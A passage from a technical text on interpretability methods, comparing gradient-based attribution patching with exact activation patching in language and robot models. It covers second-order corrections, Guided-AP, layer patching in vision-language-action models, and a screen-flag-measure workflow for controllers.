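In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error. The replacements were so large that the parabola diverged from the true curve well before the end, and the estimate overshot. Five steps brought the error below its starting value. An analyst with time for only one correction should try it on a few units with known effects before applying it to the rest.

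The results for facts are harder to explain. For Gemma-2-2B, averaging the gradient at ten points along each component's own path left an error of 40.6 percent, almost the same as the error from the five-step correction. Both methods approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so an error this large may come from something other than curvature, such as a difference between what was replaced in the estimates and in the measurements.

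The accuracy of a gradient estimate depends heavily on where the analyst reads a unit's value. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median error for neurons of 35.2 percent when they patched the input to the nonlinear function and 4.3 percent when they patched its output. Patching either has the same effect on the network if the replacement values correspond, but the path from the output to the answer contains one fewer nonlinear function. For a controller, this means scoring hidden units and gates by their outputs.

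The correction also worked when the replacement value was zero, as it is in many controller ablations. On the names task, the median error fell from 13.2 to 2.2 percent in GPT-2 and from 9.4 to 4.7 percent in Pythia-410M.

The reliability score gives many false alarms but misses few large errors. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40 percent of 3,600 estimates in Pythia-410M. It caught 89 percent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged ones were that bad. It follows that about 16 percent of all the estimates were wrong by more than half, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged ones. In GPT-2, the score flagged an attention head that ranked 7th by measured effect but only 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

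### The cost of correcting each unit separately

Correcting the gradient estimates for 10,000 components one at a time would take 10,000 Hessian-vector products. To avoid this, Zhang and Wang compute one product for all components together and read each component's correction from it. This shortcut includes interactions between components in each correction, even though activation patching replaces only one component at a time.

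In the two-signal controller, moving speed and roll together gives corrected estimates of 0.610 for speed and 0.122 for roll. The true effect of zeroing roll is 0.072, so the shared correction makes roll's estimate less accurate than the original 0.061. It also raises roll's reliability score from 0.17 to 1.0, which is a false alarm. The interaction happens to improve the estimate for speed.

Randomizing the signs of the units' changes removes the interactions on average. For example, if the analyst repeats the calculation with the change to roll reversed and averages the two results, the interaction between speed and roll cancels exactly. With thousands of units, some noise remains unless the analyst averages over many sets of signs.

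Second-order corrections are useful for screening many units at once, but rarely for checking only a few. An exact patch of one unit takes one forward pass, whereas the unit's Hessian-vector product takes a forward pass and two backward passes. Averaging the gradient along each component's own path, the slow method to which Zhang and Wang compare their correction, also takes more computation than patching. With ten points, it needs ten forward and ten backward passes per component to approximate a number that one forward pass would give exactly.

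Another option is to take the gradient halfway between the two values. With speed moved halfway to zero, the gradient gives an estimate of 0.635, compared with a true effect of 0.636. *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026) replaced whole internal states of language models and found that midpoint gradients came closer to the true effect than starting-point gradients at most places in the network. For single units, the shortcut has the same weakness as the shared correction. Moving speed and roll halfway together gives estimates of 0.712 and 0.142, and the estimate for roll is about twice its true effect.

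### Learning the correction from a few measurements

Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unmeasured units. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many units' errors on a given text have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, ranks the units by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups, and draws a small pilot sample evenly from all eight. It measures these units exactly, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimate for every unmeasured unit. It uses the remaining measurements on the units with the largest estimates.

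If five pilot units have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.40, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.104. If the analyst used the mean, the one badly estimated unit would distort the correction for all the others. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

In Gemma-2-9B, with 256 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer measured, Guided-AP gave an average error 17 to 26 percent lower than spending the same time on measuring more of the top-scoring neurons. Its error was also lower than that of the second-order corrections at the settings tested.

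The pilot has to include units with small estimates, because the errors for units with large estimates are not typical of the rest. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from only the units with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of the nine combinations and almost doubled on two Gemma tasks.

The errors may share a sign in a controller too. When a motor command is positive and levelling off towards its limit, the tanh curve bends downwards. The true $\Delta_i$ is then greater than $A_i$ for every signal entering that tanh, whether the signal pushes the command up or down, as long as the command stays positive. When the command is negative, the errors have the opposite sign. A single shift might therefore correct the estimates for one motor at one moment, but it would move them in the wrong direction after the command changes sign.

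Guided-AP can also learn a separate correction for each unit from earlier texts on the same task. For factual statements, this reduced the error in the units' estimated average effects by 75 to 79 percent without any measurements on the new texts. But on the names task it increased the error by 52 percent in one model, probably because the earlier measurements covered only units with large estimates. Where the correction helped, it would save more computation than it took to learn after 500 to 2,700 texts. A walking robot passes through similar states in every stride, so a unit's error might recur at the same point in each one. But Zhang and colleagues tested only language models.

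### Two robot models, two different answers

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, checked attribution patching against activation patching in two vision-language-action models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7. They worked with the action expert, the part of each model that generates movements. They altered the written instructions by using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as left and right, naming an absent object, or deleting the text.

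At 10,000 recorded moments, they ran the model on the altered instruction and estimated how replacing each layer's values with those from the original instruction would change the error between the predicted movement and a demonstration. They then measured the exact change for some of the layers.

In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between estimates and measurements was 0.946. In $\pi_{0.5}$ it was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. The measured effects in $\pi_{0.5}$ were larger than the estimates in most layers, especially the early ones. The worst estimates had the wrong sign. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between −0.05 and −0.35, at least 38 times larger in magnitude.

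Leaving out the reversed directions did not solve the problem. It raised the correlation between the sizes only to 0.097, and the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251. An analyst who trusted attribution patching on $\pi_{0.5}$ because it had held up on GR00T N1.7 would have been badly misled.

Part of the disagreement may come from what they patched and scored. They replaced a whole layer's attention output, a much larger change than replacing one neuron, and Kramár and colleagues expected gradient estimates to be less reliable for such large parts. The target was also a squared error, which adds its own curvature. Scoring one component of the movement might give better agreement. But GR00T N1.7 went through the same procedure, so these choices cannot be the whole explanation.

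Wulff and Cangelosi used recorded demonstrations and ran no rollouts. Their measurements show that a layer affects the predicted movement, but a change that increases the distance from the demonstration might still lead to a successful grasp.

### Exact patching of whole layers

There are few enough layers to measure their effects exactly by patching. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes more than 775,000 activation-patching runs on $\pi_{0.5}$ and two other robot models, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. The researchers wanted to know which layers of the part that processes images and text supply the information the action expert uses.

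They placed two objects, such as an apple and a banana, on opposite sides of a scene and patched values between runs with different instructions or swapped objects. They measured how far the patch moved the predicted path towards the other object, from 0 for no movement to 1 for all the way. In MolmoBot, patching the connection from layer 24 alone moved the path more than halfway, and patching three neighbouring connections moved it almost 70 percent of the way. Most other single connections had little effect. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the best single connection moved the path about 35 percent of the way and the best three together about 70 percent.

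In a control condition, the researchers changed the instruction and swapped the objects at the same time, so that the requested object was different but in the same place. Patching any connection then moved the path by at most 2.2 percent. The connections evidently carry the target's location to the action expert, after earlier layers have identified which object the instruction refers to.

All these measurements come from the first moment of an episode, with only 13 pairs of objects, so the researchers also tested whole episodes. They trained a version of MolmoBot with an action expert that reads only layers 23 to 25 of 36. This version succeeded in 46.7 percent of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9 percent for the original.

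Comparing single layers gives stronger evidence for the patching result, because both versions kept one connection and got the same amount of extra training. The version that kept layer 24 succeeded in 44.5 percent of episodes, and the one that kept layer 12 succeeded in 17.8 percent. Testing several other layers would show whether layer 24 is unusually good or layer 12 is unusually poor. On a real robot, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 67 of 100 trials with only layers 14 to 16 supplying the action expert, and in 64 of 100 with all 18.

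These results seem to contradict those of Wulff and Cangelosi, who found strong effects in the early layers of $\pi_{0.5}$, but the two studies intervened in different places. Wulff and Cangelosi patched the action expert's own attention outputs, whereas *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* covers the information the action expert receives from the rest of the model. The changes to the instructions and the targets also differed. Even within one model, a layer's importance depends on where the intervention is made, what replaces the original activations, and which output is measured.

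### Screen, flag and measure

For a large controller, a practical check starts by computing $A_i$ for every unit, with one motor command as the target and each unit's output as its value. Averaging $|A_i|$ over many recorded moments reduces the chance of missing a unit because of cancellation at one moment.

The next step is to flag doubtful estimates. In a smooth network, the analyst can use the reliability score, preferably with random signs to reduce the interactions. In a ReLU network, the analyst can also run a backward pass on the second input and flag units whose gradients differ greatly between the two inputs. This would catch the unit with a threshold of 10, but it also flags some accurate estimates, because all the other units change between the inputs too.

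The analyst then measures the top-scoring and flagged units exactly. If there are too many flagged units, the analyst can rank them by $|A_i|(1 + R_i)$, which puts first those that could have a large effect once the curvature is added. Zhang and Wang recommend correcting flagged estimates, but for any single unit an exact measurement takes less computation than a correction and leaves no remainder.

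The analyst should use some measurements on a random sample of the low-scoring units that were not flagged. If none of 60 sampled units has a large effect, the analyst can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the unflagged low-scoring units have one. If none of 300 does, the limit falls to 1 percent, but in a group of 10,000 that could still mean about 100 missed units. The analyst can also use the median error in this sample to correct the other estimates.

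To look for rarer misses, Kramár and colleagues patch random sets of the remaining units, much as in random-set ablation, and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the largest effect still hidden. The limit assumes that the effects of the units in a set roughly add up, which fails if the units can replace one another.

Units that pass the one-step check still need rollouts, and so do a few low-scoring units, because gradients can miss important units. In the walking controller, the gradients for one hip torque missed five of the seven memory cells that Rush and colleagues found to be essential as a group. A random sample of 40 cells from outside the five top scorers would have included at least one of the missed cells 87 percent of the time. Disabling that cell alone might have changed nothing, so the sample should also include sets of cells to disable together.
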